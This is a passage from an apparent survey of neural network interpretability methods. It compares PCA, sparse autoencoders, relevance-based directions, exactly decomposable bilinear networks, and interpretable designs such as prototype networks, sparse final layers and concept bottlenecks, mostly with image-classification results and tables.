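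PCA guarantees that the first ten components contain at least as much variance as any ten neurons. Deleting them therefore removes more of the activations, which explains part of the damage. Comparing components and neurons with equal total variance would show whether the components matter more per unit of variance. But for someone who has time to study only ten directions, comparing ten components with ten neurons is more relevant.

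Results from an image generator are less encouraging. In *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied how Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions, represents 188 concepts such as "nurse" and "affection". They tried several methods, including PCA on the network's activations. Pictures rebuilt from the components scored an average of 83.0 for similarity to the originals, compared with 86.2 for the researchers' own method. PCA slightly outscored k-means (82.5) and non-negative matrix factorisation (80.0), which builds each activation by adding patterns without subtracting any.

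However, when Chefer and colleagues displayed the leading components for several concepts, they did not find them coherent or interpretable. They also asked people to choose between explanations, but left out PCA because it does not produce words. Still, the case shows that components can preserve most of what a network represents without corresponding to anything a person can name.

### Sparse autoencoders

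The usual remedy for polysemantic neurons is now the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. Its encoder turns a list of activations into a much longer list of feature values, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature value by that feature's direction and sums the results to approximate the original activations. This is the same idea as the sparse codes of Zarka and colleagues, except that the autoencoder is trained to reproduce activations, without class labels. Some versions keep a fixed number of the largest feature values and set the rest to zero, instead of penalizing large values.

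Colin and colleagues, for example, found 7,680 features in a layer with 768 activations and used only 38 of them to describe each image patch. PCA could find at most 768 components, and nearly all of them would have nonzero values for every patch. In the example with cats, buses and flowers, a sparse autoencoder can have one feature for each, so it avoids the problem PCA has.

The clearest direct comparison with PCA is *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, which studies a small language model, Pythia-70M. A language model describes what activates each feature, and the feature's score depends on how well that description predicts its activations on other text. Sparse features scored higher than all the alternatives tested. According to *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026), these alternatives included PCA and ICA, and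 the advantage was greatest in early layers.

In vision, researchers have mostly compared sparse features with neurons. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with 481 people, using ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Participants found directions from methods such as sparse autoencoders easier to interpret than neurons, especially in deeper layers. Dey and colleagues found that principal components in AlexNet were also easier to interpret than neurons, but the two studies used different networks and tasks, so we can't tell whether sparse features or components are easier to interpret.

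How researchers ask the question also matters. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students looked at pictures for each feature or neuron and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it was interpretable. Such ratings measure whether people feel they understand, while Colin and colleagues (2026) measured whether people actually did. They analysed 13,400 answers from 377 participants about sparse features in six vision transformers.

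In one task, people studied examples of a feature and then clicked where they expected it to appear in a new photograph. Suppose the activation at the clicked spot is higher than at a share p of the pixels, and the average activation is higher than at a share p_μ. For a click above the average, the score is

s = 0.5 + 0.5 (p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ)

A click at the average level scores 0.5 and a click at the peak scores 1. If p_μ is 0.7 and p is 0.85, the score is 0.75. In the other task, people wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and a program measured how similar the descriptions were across people.

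| Network | Training | Location score (out of 100) | Agreement of descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

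People were most confident about DINOv2, the network on which they located features worst and agreed least. The impression that a direction is easy to understand is therefore weak evidence that it is, and the same caution applies to Shen's pictures. Features that responded in a small part of the photograph were generally easier to understand, but this pattern is tentative because it is based on only six networks.

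Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the language-model test to photographs by having a program caption each patch. They tried 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision network and dataset. In every combination, the autoencoder reproduced at least 89% of the variance in the activations, but the average score for the descriptions ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43, where 1 would be perfect prediction. Common measures of interpretability mostly did not agree with one another or with this score. In a check with 16 people, the program's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.62, but the check used only 14 images, so the plausible range was 0.13 to 0.87.

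Several studies cited by Chiaburu and colleagues found that sparse features can also be unstable. PCA has an advantage here because the same data always give the same components, apart from their signs, as long as the eigenvalues differ. Neither method guarantees that the network uses the resulting directions. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a feature may not influence the output even if the images that activate it most strongly form a coherent set. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats features as hypotheses that researchers should test by changing a feature and observing what the network does.

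### Directions chosen for their effect on the output

Another approach is to build the effect on the output into the choice of directions. Koyamada, Koyama and colleagues (2014), in *Principal Sensitivity Analysis*, did this for pixels. For each image x, they computed the gradient g(x), which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the network's output for a given digit. They then found the eigenvectors of

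K = average of g(x)g(x)ᵀ

which amounts to uncentred PCA on the gradients instead of the images. The first eigenvector is the direction in which a small change to the image affects the output most.

The first test used noisy copies of ten fixed digit shapes. The third direction for the digit 9 had its largest weights on the top edge, which a 9 has and a 4 lacks, and it affected the choice between 9 and 4 more than the first direction did. On MNIST the directions were harder to read, because the same pixel can belong to different parts of a digit in different people's handwriting. Directions chosen for their effect on the network may still be hard for a person to understand.

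Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, applied a similar idea to the activations of a layer. Uncentred PCA finds a set of directions U that maximises the average of

(Uᵀa)ᵀ(Uᵀa)

where a is the list of activations. Their method, principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), maximises the average of

(Uᵀa)ᵀ(Uᵀc)

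where c measures how strongly the output responds to each activation. The solution consists of the leading eigenvectors of the average of acᵀ + caᵀ. If c equals a, PRCA reduces to uncentred PCA.

For example, suppose the activations of two neurons for four images are (4, 1), (−4, 1), (4, 2) and (−4, 2), and the output is the second activation. The average squares are 16 and 2.5, so PCA's first component is the first neuron, which has no effect on the output. For every image, c is (0, 1). The average of acᵀ + caᵀ therefore has a 3 in the second neuron's diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere, so PRCA's first component is the second neuron.

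To compare the methods, Chormai and colleagues kept only one direction in a layer and computed a heatmap showing which patches of the photograph contributed to the prediction through that direction. They then removed patches, starting with the most relevant, and tracked the network's output for the correct class. The output falls quickly if the heatmap is accurate, so a low score is good. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Shapley values are two ways of dividing a prediction among its inputs.

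| Network and method | Random direction | Most relevant feature map | PCA | PRCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, version 1, LRP | 9.28 | 7.67 | 7.92 | 5.36 |
| VGG-16, version 2, LRP | 8.22 | 6.81 | 6.45 | 4.91 |
| NFNet-F0, LRP | 5.46 | 4.55 | 6.64 | 3.84 |
| VGG-16, version 1, Shapley | 8.82 | 7.30 | 6.07 | 5.75 |
| VGG-16, version 2, Shapley | 8.06 | 6.93 | 5.85 | 5.56 |
| ResNet-18 on scenes, LRP | 4.81 | 3.98 | 3.89 | 3.80 |

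A feature map is the output of one convolutional unit, so the second column of scores represents single neurons. PRCA did best in every setting. PCA did better than the neurons in four settings and worse in two, though the differences in the first and last rows are within the margin of error. The comparison favored the neurons, because Chormai and colleagues picked them for their relevance and the principal components only for their variance. On NFNet-F0, the most modern of the networks, the leading principal component did worse than even a random direction.

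Components therefore summarise a layer's variance better than neurons do. In AlexNet, they also preserve accuracy better and make more sense to people. Neither is consistently better on the heatmap test, though neurons have a clear lead on NFNet-F0. The tests with named concepts favour neurons over random directions, but don't show that neurons are better than components.

One direction rarely covers everything a network uses to recognise an object. Chormai and colleagues developed a second method that divides a layer into several subspaces, each relevant to the prediction for different images or different parts of an image. For a photograph of a basketball game, four subspaces separated the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. All these methods need a sample of images to estimate which directions matter. In networks with bilinear layers, which multiply pairs of weighted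 sums, researchers can instead use the weights alone to compute eigenvectors with a known effect on the output.

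## Can a trained network be rewritten exactly in readable components?

A trained network can be rewritten exactly in readable components, but only if it was designed to allow this. One suitable design uses a single bilinear layer, which multiplies pairs of weighted sums and uses no other nonlinear function. Linear algebra can turn the trained weights of such a network into components much like those of Shen's classifier without changing its outputs. On MNIST, these networks are about as accurate as the deep network in Shen's comparison. Many of their leading components are easy to describe, though some have two meanings or make sense only in combination with others.

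### From products to squares

Where an ordinary neuron computes one weighted sum of its inputs, a bilinear neuron computes two, with weights w and v, and multiplies them:

(w · x)(v · x)

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, recommended bilinear layers because they are much easier to analyse mathematically. A ReLU switches on for some images and off for others, so the formula linking pixels to scores changes from image to image, whereas a bilinear network uses the same formula for every image.

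Suppose a network has one bilinear layer, and the output for class a gives neuron h the weight p_ah. The score of the class is

s_a(x) = Σ p_ah (w_h · x)(v_h · x)

Multiplying out the brackets gives a sum over pairs of pixels, each with a fixed coefficient. These coefficients form a matrix

B_a = Σ p_ah w_h v_hᵀ

and the score is xᵀB_a x. The entry for pixels 3 and 7 and the entry for pixels 7 and 3 multiply the same product, so replacing both with their average leaves the score unchanged. The result is the symmetric matrix Q_a = ½(B_a + B_aᵀ). Like a covariance matrix, it has eigenvectors at right angles to each other. If these are q₁, q₂ and so on, each of length 1, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, then

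s_a(x) = Σ λᵢ(qᵢ · x)²

The network's score for a class is therefore exactly a weighted sum of squared projections, with the eigenvalues as weights. Unlike the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, these can be negative. A pattern with a positive eigenvalue raises the class's score, and one with a negative eigenvalue lowers it.

For example, suppose a network recognises the digit 1 from the brightness x₁ of a vertical stroke and the brightness x₂ of a horizontal bar across the middle. If its only neuron has the weights w = (1, 2) and v = (1, −2), the score is

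(x₁ + 2x₂)(x₁ − 2x₂) = x₁² − 4x₂²

Both weighted sums mix the stroke with the bar, but the eigenvectors separate them. The eigenvectors are (1, 0), with eigenvalue 1, and (0, 1), with eigenvalue −4.

| Image | x₁ | x₂ | Stroke term | Bar term | Score for "1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 | −0.04 | 0.77 |
| A 4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.81 | −1.00 | −0.19 |

Without the negative eigenvalue, both images would score 0.81.

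### Class subspaces as a special case

The class-subspace score is also a sum of squared projections. Its matrix has eigenvalue 1 for every principal component that Shen's program keeps and 0 for every other direction. A bilinear layer can compute this score by using each kept component as both w and v. Shen's basic classifier is therefore a bilinear network whose weights come from PCA instead of gradient descent.

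Having only zeros and ones as eigenvalues limits the classifier. The average shape of an 8 and a minor variation in its slant count equally, even if one is much better evidence for an 8. No pattern can lower a digit's score directly, so a horizontal bar counts against a 1 only by raising the scores of other digits, such as 4. In a trained bilinear network, gradient descent uses the labels to set both the patterns and the size and sign of their eigenvalues.

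### Digits and clothes

In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) trained such networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. A linear step turns the 784 pixels into 512 numbers, a bilinear layer follows, and another linear step produces the ten scores. Because the first step is linear, every eigenvector corresponds to a pixel pattern that can be displayed as a picture.

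The MNIST networks reached up to 98.2% accuracy, compared with 96.12% for Shen's best class subspaces and 98.15% for the deep network. Weighted sums of squares can therefore match the deep network's accuracy when gradient descent sets the patterns and weights.

Each digit has 512 eigenvectors, but few have eigenvalues large enough to matter. In an earlier workshop paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept only the ten with the largest eigenvalues for each digit and lost less than 1% of the accuracy. Those 100 eigenvectors are fewer than the roughly 130 principal components in Shen's basic version, which reached only 93.49% accuracy. Using labels to choose directions therefore gives much better accuracy for the same number of directions.

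The leading positive eigenvectors for MNIST resemble either a whole digit or one of its strokes. For the digit 5, the first two respond to the horizontal top stroke at slightly different heights, and the next two to the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors are less intuitive, but often show a stroke that would turn the digit into another. For example, the first negative eigenvector for 4 marks a stroke that would make it a 9.

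Negative evidence can decide the label. For one badly drawn 5, the positive eigenvectors raised the scores for 5, 6 and 8 about equally. The network still classified it correctly because the negative eigenvectors lowered the score for 5 much less than the scores for 6 and 8.

On Fashion-MNIST, the leading eigenvectors mostly detect edges in particular places, such as the gap between trouser legs. An edge detector has positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other. Squaring its output helps because the result is large when one side is bright and the other dark, whichever side is bright. If both sides are bright, the positive and negative contributions cancel.

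*Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (Abohwo and Mosen, 2025) compares the accuracy of bilinear layers with that of similar layers that apply a nonlinear function to one of the two weighted sums before multiplying them. The table gives averages over five runs of small two-layer networks. GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU, and SQS is the function the paper proposes.

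| Function applied to one weighted sum | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None (bilinear) | 97.80% | 84.61% |
| ReLU | 97.70% | 84.22% |
| GELU | 97.89% | 86.81% |
| SQS | 97.85% | 86.16% |

Bilinear layers are almost as accurate as GELU on digits but 2.2 percentage points less accurate on clothes. SQS recovers most of that difference, and its leading eigenvectors resemble those of a bilinear network, but its score is no longer exactly a sum of weighted squares. All four networks are well below LeNet-5's accuracy of 91.08%, perhaps partly because Abohwo and Mosen added strong noise to the training images.

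### Repeated runs and noisy training

A description of one trained network carries over to the next only if their eigenvectors are similar. Pearce and colleagues compared the top eigenvectors from five training runs and found cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, which were generally higher for larger networks. These similarities correspond to angles of about 26 to 37 degrees, whereas two random directions in a space this large are almost always close to 90 degrees apart.

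The training method strongly affects how readable the eigenvectors are. Without added noise, they put large weights on scattered pixels near the border, where digits rarely have ink. Adding random noise to the training images removed these weights and made the eigenvectors look more like digits. Accuracy rose from 97.6% without noise to 98.1% with moderate noise. The strongest noise, about three times as large as an average digit, produced the most digit-like eigenvectors but lowered accuracy to 97.2%.

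Pearce and colleagues also write in the main text that noise reduces the number of important eigenvectors, but their measurements in the appendix show an increase. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, did reduce the number. Other common training methods did less for readability. For example, shifting the training images by up to seven pixels produced several copies of the same pattern at different positions.

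In the workshop paper, networks trained with both noise and weight decay were as accurate as those trained with neither, but produced much cleaner pictures. So equally accurate networks can differ greatly in readability, even when the same method decomposes both exactly.

### Recovering a hidden rule

A clear picture can be misleading, so Pearce and colleagues also tried a case with a known answer. In 2023, Stephen Casper had published a network that sorted MNIST images into "true" and "false" by a secret rule, and challenged others to find it. The rule was to label an image "true" if it closely resembled one particular picture of a 1, or the same picture with light and dark reversed. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the challenge with a combination of methods, but they needed the original dataset and a hint about what to look for.

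Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same rule and decomposed the difference between its "true" and "false" scores. One eigenvalue was 0.19, and none of the others exceeded 0.04 in size. The leading eigenvector matched the secret picture and was enough by itself to perform the task.

One eigenvector can detect both a picture and its negative. For example, suppose the secret picture has four pixels, (1, 1, 0, 0), and the eigenvector is (½, ½, −½, −½).

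| Image | Weighted sum | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Secret picture (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Its negative (0, 0, 1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| All bright (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Half right (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The network also needed a constant to set how close a resemblance had to be. Without one, it fitted patterns in the training images that did not carry over to new images.

This is good evidence that the eigenvectors can reveal what a network computes, but the rule suited the method unusually well. The rule is almost a squared projection, so a network built from squared projections can represent it with one component. A rule about the number of closed loops in a digit would be a harder test. Pearce and colleagues also had to train a new network, because their method does not work on the design that Casper used.

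### Images that exploit the eigenvectors

Pearce and colleagues also checked the eigenvectors by using them to change the network's answers. From the weights alone, they computed masks, which are patterns that can be added to any image. Adding an eigenvector itself would not be precise enough because eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so each mask has a dot product of 1 with its own eigenvector and 0 with the other nine in a chosen set.

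Masks made from the leading eigenvectors for the digit 3 lowered accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and made the network label more images as 3. The masks did not look like a 3, even though the eigenvector did. Making them required no test images or search, whereas attacks such as DeepFool have to run the network on an image to find a change that makes it misclassify that image.

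In a network trained without noise, a mask also worked when confined to border pixels that are bright in fewer than 1% of the images. The stray border weights hardly matter for ordinary digits, but anyone who inspects the eigenvectors can find and exploit them.

### Several layers

Each added bilinear layer doubles the number of pixel values that can be multiplied together, so two layers multiply up to four and L layers up to 2^L. The workshop paper handled two layers by treating each eigenvector of the second layer as an output of the first, with its own set of eigenvectors. This is exact, but a network 300 neurons wide can have 300 × 300 = 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors for each digit, and a third layer would raise the number to 27 million.

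Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, looked for a shorter description. They call their stacked bilinear networks χ-nets and add a constant 1 to the inputs of each layer, so that the formula can include products of fewer pixels. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. It rewrites the layers from first to last so that the directions within each layer are at right angles and have the same scale.
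2. It works back from the output to measure how much each direction contributes to the whole network.
3. It removes the directions that contribute least.

The first two steps leave the network's outputs unchanged, and the third is an approximation. The algorithm guarantees a limit on how much the approximation changes the network's coefficients, but not on how much it changes the loss or accuracy.

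χ-nets were tested on greyscale versions of SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. A linear model reaches only 23% accuracy on these images.

| Number of layers | χ-net | ReLU network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% | 1.9 points |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% | 2.2 points |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% | 1.9 points |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% | 1.5 points |

The ReLU networks were more accurate than the χ-nets at every depth, although the abstract describes the χ-nets' accuracy as equal to the baseline. Dooms and colleagues also found that ReLU networks benefited from longer training, while χ-nets sometimes did not.

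In the three-layer network, the algorithm could remove about 70% of the directions without reducing accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss. Analysing the layers one at a time would have missed this, because a layer can compute many things that later layers don't use. The layers seemed to use between 83 and 229 directions when analysed separately, but only between about 2 and 13 when measured by their effect on the whole network.

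The first two layers were almost linear, since about 90% of the strength of their interactions came from products with the constant 1. Dooms and colleagues therefore treated the earlier layers as linear and traced the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels, which produced pictures that looked like typical digits. The pictures are approximate because they leave out the other interactions. Deeper networks may rely more on these other interactions, which Dooms and colleagues expect to be harder to interpret.

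### What exactness leaves open

Like the tensor similarity of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, this decomposition does not apply directly to ordinary ReLU networks. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) shows how to approximate simple ordinary networks with quadratic formulas, assuming the inputs follow a bell curve. For networks trained on MNIST, the formulas explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs. But the method helps little when the best quadratic formula fits a network poorly.

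Further training can also make a trained network bilinear. Pearce and colleagues did this with a 1.1-billion-parameter language model by gradually removing its nonlinear function. Its loss ended up about 0.05 higher than when the same model was trained for equally long without the change. However, the result is a new network, and its eigenvectors may not describe how the old one worked.

An exact decomposition is also not unique. A classifier's label depends only on which score is highest, so adding the same amount to all ten scores changes no prediction. If that amount is c times the squared length of the bilinear layer's input, every eigenvalue rises by c, and a large enough c makes all the negative ones positive. Whether a pattern counts as evidence against a 5 or as weak evidence for it is therefore partly a matter of convention. Decomposing the difference between two scores, as in the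 hidden-rule test, avoids this problem.

Individual components can be unstable too. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) describes networks that learn quadratic features from a language model's activations. The networks recovered a stable subspace, but the individual components differed between networks.

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) try to define what makes one exact description better than another. They measure the length of an explanation in bits and divide it into two parts. Representation complexity is the number of bits needed to write down the components and their connections, and interpretation complexity is the number needed to relate the components to ideas a person already has. The best explanation is the shortest one that reproduces what each component does to within a chosen error.

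Their worked example is a small linear network that identifies an animal and its colour from 64 numbers. Writing it as one block takes 2,096 bits, at 8 bits per weight and 16 for each block or connection. Splitting it into blocks that partly share their inputs takes 1,824 bits, and separating the colour calculation completely takes 1,744. The last version is the shortest and the easiest to explain, since each part does one thing.

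A shorter description of a network isn't always easier to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues show that shortening the description improves the explanation only if it saves at least as many bits as it adds in interpretation. A program can count the bits needed to write down a network, but the number needed to interpret it depends on the person. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that mathematical simplicity does not guarantee human understanding. They discuss the conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of capable systems, but their proofs do not assume it. The work is theoretical and includes no experiments on trained image networks.

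In the bilinear MNIST networks, a symmetric 512 by 512 matrix has 131,328 separate entries, while ten eigenvectors and their eigenvalues take only 5,130 numbers. But in the workshop paper, the three images that most strongly activated the top eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. Pearce and colleagues think a negative eigenvector that detects horizontal lines cancels this response, so a person who looked only at the top eigenvector would misunderstand its role. The second positive eigenvector for 1 has one slant in its positive weights and another in its negative weights. Squaring removes the sign, so a large value could come from either slant.

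## Is it better to design for interpretability or to explain afterwards?

A deep network with a simplified final layer can come within two percentage points of an ordinary network's accuracy on ImageNet, so designing for interpretability need not reduce accuracy much. However, people can follow only the last step of such a network. The earlier layers, which turn pixels into features, still need explaining afterwards, and so does any network that its users can't redesign.

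### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, pointed out that researchers call models interpretable for quite different reasons. A model can be transparent in three senses:

1. A person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time (simulatability).
2. Each input, weight and step has a meaning that a person can state (decomposability).
3. People understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it always reaches the same solution (algorithmic transparency).

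None of the PCA-based classifiers is simple enough for a person to simulate by hand. Shen's basic network has about 130 components with 784 weights each, so classifying one digit takes about 102,000 multiplications, or 28 hours at one per second. Adding two rotated copies of every component brings the total to about 306,000 weights, before counting the error groups. The two-layer network that Shen trained by gradient descent has only slightly more, at 317,600.

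| Model | Parts | Can a person simulate it? | Do the parts have a clear meaning? | Is the training procedure clear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic class subspaces | 130 components | No | The leading components do | Yes, one PCA per digit |
| PCANet on MNIST | 16 filters and over 300,000 classifier weights | No | The filters do, the codes mostly don't | Yes, PCA twice and a linear support vector machine |
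| PixelHop | Four sets of filters, 200 regression outputs and a support vector machine | No | The filters do, the groups within each class have no names | Mostly, but the clustering can depend on its starting point |

All three models are most transparent in their training procedure. PCA has a single solution if the eigenvalues differ, whereas Lipton notes that nobody can guarantee in advance that deep learning will work on a new problem. But a clear procedure can produce a model that no one can follow. Alotaibi and Wilson built their network without backpropagation, but it has 937 layers and nearly 47,000 filters. A nearest-neighbour classifier needs no training, yet comparing one digit with all 60,000 MNIST training images by hand would take 47 million subtractions.

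Anyone can simulate a network with five weights, even if gradient descent set them and no theorem guarantees that they are the best ones. This suggests that a model can also be simulatable without being algorithmically transparent, although the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats every simulatable model as algorithmically transparent.

Lipton also rejected the common view that linear models are always easier to interpret than deep networks. To match a deep network, a linear model often needs elaborate inputs that have no obvious meaning. PCANet fits this description, since its final classifier is linear but takes tens of thousands of code counts as input.

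### Rudin's argument

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for interpretable design. It concerns decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) takes the same position and lists handwriting recognition as a low-stakes use, so MNIST is only a test case for this debate.

Rudin first objects to explaining a black box with a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the simpler model matched the black box on every input, people could use it instead. If it doesn't, some of its explanations are wrong, and users can't tell which.

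Even a model that closely imitates another's predictions can mislead about how the other works. US courts use a proprietary score called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replied that COMPAS might depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. Rudin would rather call such imitations "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

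This objection applies less to experiments that test the trained network itself, such as removing a component and measuring the loss of accuracy. Their results can be true even if they cover only part of what the network does. Rudin would also count a model with a perfectly faithful explanation as interpretable. The bilinear networks have such an explanation, but a person who looks at a single eigenvector can still misjudge its role.

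Rudin also disputes the belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. An algorithm called CORELS used data from a Florida county to produce three rules based on age, sex and past offences. The rules predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. But understanding the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions considerably.

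A more general argument concerns the Rashomon set, the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. Underspecification can make this set large, and if the set is also varied, it probably contains a model that a person can understand. But this doesn't prove that such a model exists for any particular task or that anyone can find it.

The results on digits fit this argument, since several quite different methods reach 97% to 99% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the best-known PCA-based classifiers stay below 80%, while deep networks exceed 95%. An equally accurate transparent model may exist, but someone choosing a classifier needs one that is already available. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision and proposes building interpretable steps into deep networks.

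### Testing saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most for a prediction. Rudin shows maps for a photograph of a husky that look essentially the same for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". Such a map may show which pixels the network used, but not how it used them.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, working back layer by layer from the output, and recomputed the maps after each step. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its learned behaviour should change substantially.

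| Method | What the map shows | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much a small change in each pixel affects the class score | Clear change |
| GradCAM | The same for the outputs of the last convolutional layer | Clear change |
| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values set to zero at every ReLU | Almost none |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Almost none |
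| Gradient times input | The gradient multiplied by the pixel's brightness | Similar to the eye, but the signs change |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients added up between a baseline image and the real one, times the difference | Similar to the eye, but the signs change |

Some maps look convincing regardless of the weights because they multiply the gradient by the input. Suppose a black pixel has brightness 0 and a pixel in a pen stroke has 0.9. If their gradients are 3 and −2, the map shows 0 and −1.8. If random weights change the gradients to −1 and 4, it shows 0 and 3.6. The background stays at zero either way, so the digit remains visible.

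Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the digits, and its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that uses neither a network nor training data.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions whether the test separates the model's effect from other influences. On tasks designed to separate them, guided backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient, so the original result may depend partly on the task. A map can also pass the test by changing with the weights and still misrepresent how the network uses the image.

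As an explanation of the deep network, Shen's components would fail this test completely, because they don't depend on its weights.

### Prototypes and subspaces inside a deep network

Prototype networks keep the convolutional layers of a deep network but change how it classifies images. In ProtoPNet, which Rudin helped develop, the convolutional layers convert each patch of a photograph into a list of numbers. The network compares these lists with those of stored prototypes, which are patches of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It finds the best match for each prototype in the picture, then scores each species by a weighted sum of the match strengths.

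In *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space*, Wang, Liu and colleagues combined this design with class subspaces. Their network, TesNet, learns ten directions for each class. Extra terms in the training loss keep the directions within a class nearly at right angles to one another and push the subspaces of different classes apart. The program then replaces each direction with the best-matching patch from a training photograph of the same class, so that people can see what the direction represents.

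For a direction b, TesNet computes

s_b = max pᵀb

where the maximum runs over the lists p for all patches of the image. Shen's score also uses weighted sums, but of pixels in fixed positions. TesNet can find a bird's head anywhere because it compares learned features and keeps the best match.

The class subspaces can't all be at right angles to each other. The ResNet-34 patches have 64 features, which leaves room for only six separate ten-dimensional subspaces. The main test had 200 bird species, so many species must share directions.

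### A few features per class

Another approach simplifies the final layer. A standard ResNet-50 computes 2,048 features and gives each one a weight for every class. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) reduces these to 50 features and assigns exactly five to each class. A class's score is the unweighted sum of its five features, with no added constant.

Their program starts with a trained network and chooses the features and their class assignments together. It favours features that correlate with their assigned classes and avoids features that are too similar to each other. No two classes may have the same set of five features, which is easy to satisfy even on ImageNet because there are more than two million ways to choose five features out of 50. The program then fixes the assignments and retrains the rest of the network so that the features adapt to them.

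This makes some errors predictable. One network used four of the same features for Dobermans and Rottweilers and distinguished them only by the fifth, which responded to the head. When a photograph of a Doberman didn't show the head, the network classified it as a Rottweiler.

The next table compares each design with an ordinary network of the same type. "Birds" is CUB-200-2011, a set of about 12,000 photographs, and "Cars" is Stanford Cars, which covers 196 car models.

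| Design | Network | Images | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-34 | Birds | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| TesNet | ResNet-34 | Birds | 82.2% | 82.8% |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-34 | Cars | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| TesNet | ResNet-34 | Cars | 92.6% | 90.9% |
| QPM | ResNet-50 | Birds | 86.6% | 85.1% |
| QPM | ResNet-50 | Cars | 92.1% | 91.8% |
| QPM | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | 74.2% |

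TesNet classified birds more accurately than the ordinary network for all six network types tested, by as much as eight points for VGG-16. A restriction on the final layers alone is unlikely to produce such a gain. The additional training terms may have helped, or the ordinary networks may have been poorly tuned.

Retraining is essential for QPM. A method that leaves the original features unchanged and uses an average of five per class reached only 58.0% accuracy on ImageNet. Because QPM retrains the features, it produces a new network, and the new features don't explain the ResNet-50 it came from.

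Other results confirm that the final layer can be very sparse. *Take 5* (2023) introduced an earlier version of QPM that kept 97% to 100% of the original accuracy on four datasets. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer* (2025) reports 75.7% accuracy on ImageNet using only 0.24% of the final layer's weights, or about five per class if the layer has 2,048 features. *DINO-QPM* (2026) adapts QPM to large pretrained vision models.

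The sum of five features is easy to follow, but computing each feature still takes almost all of ResNet-50. Norrenbrock and colleagues expect some features to have several unrelated meanings, and they did not measure how well individual features match human concepts.

### Named concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the concepts in advance. One part of the network estimates how likely the picture is to show each concept, such as black wings, and another predicts the species from these estimates. A user can correct a mistaken estimate and see whether the prediction changes. For example, a radiologist could tell a model that an X-ray shows bone spurs.

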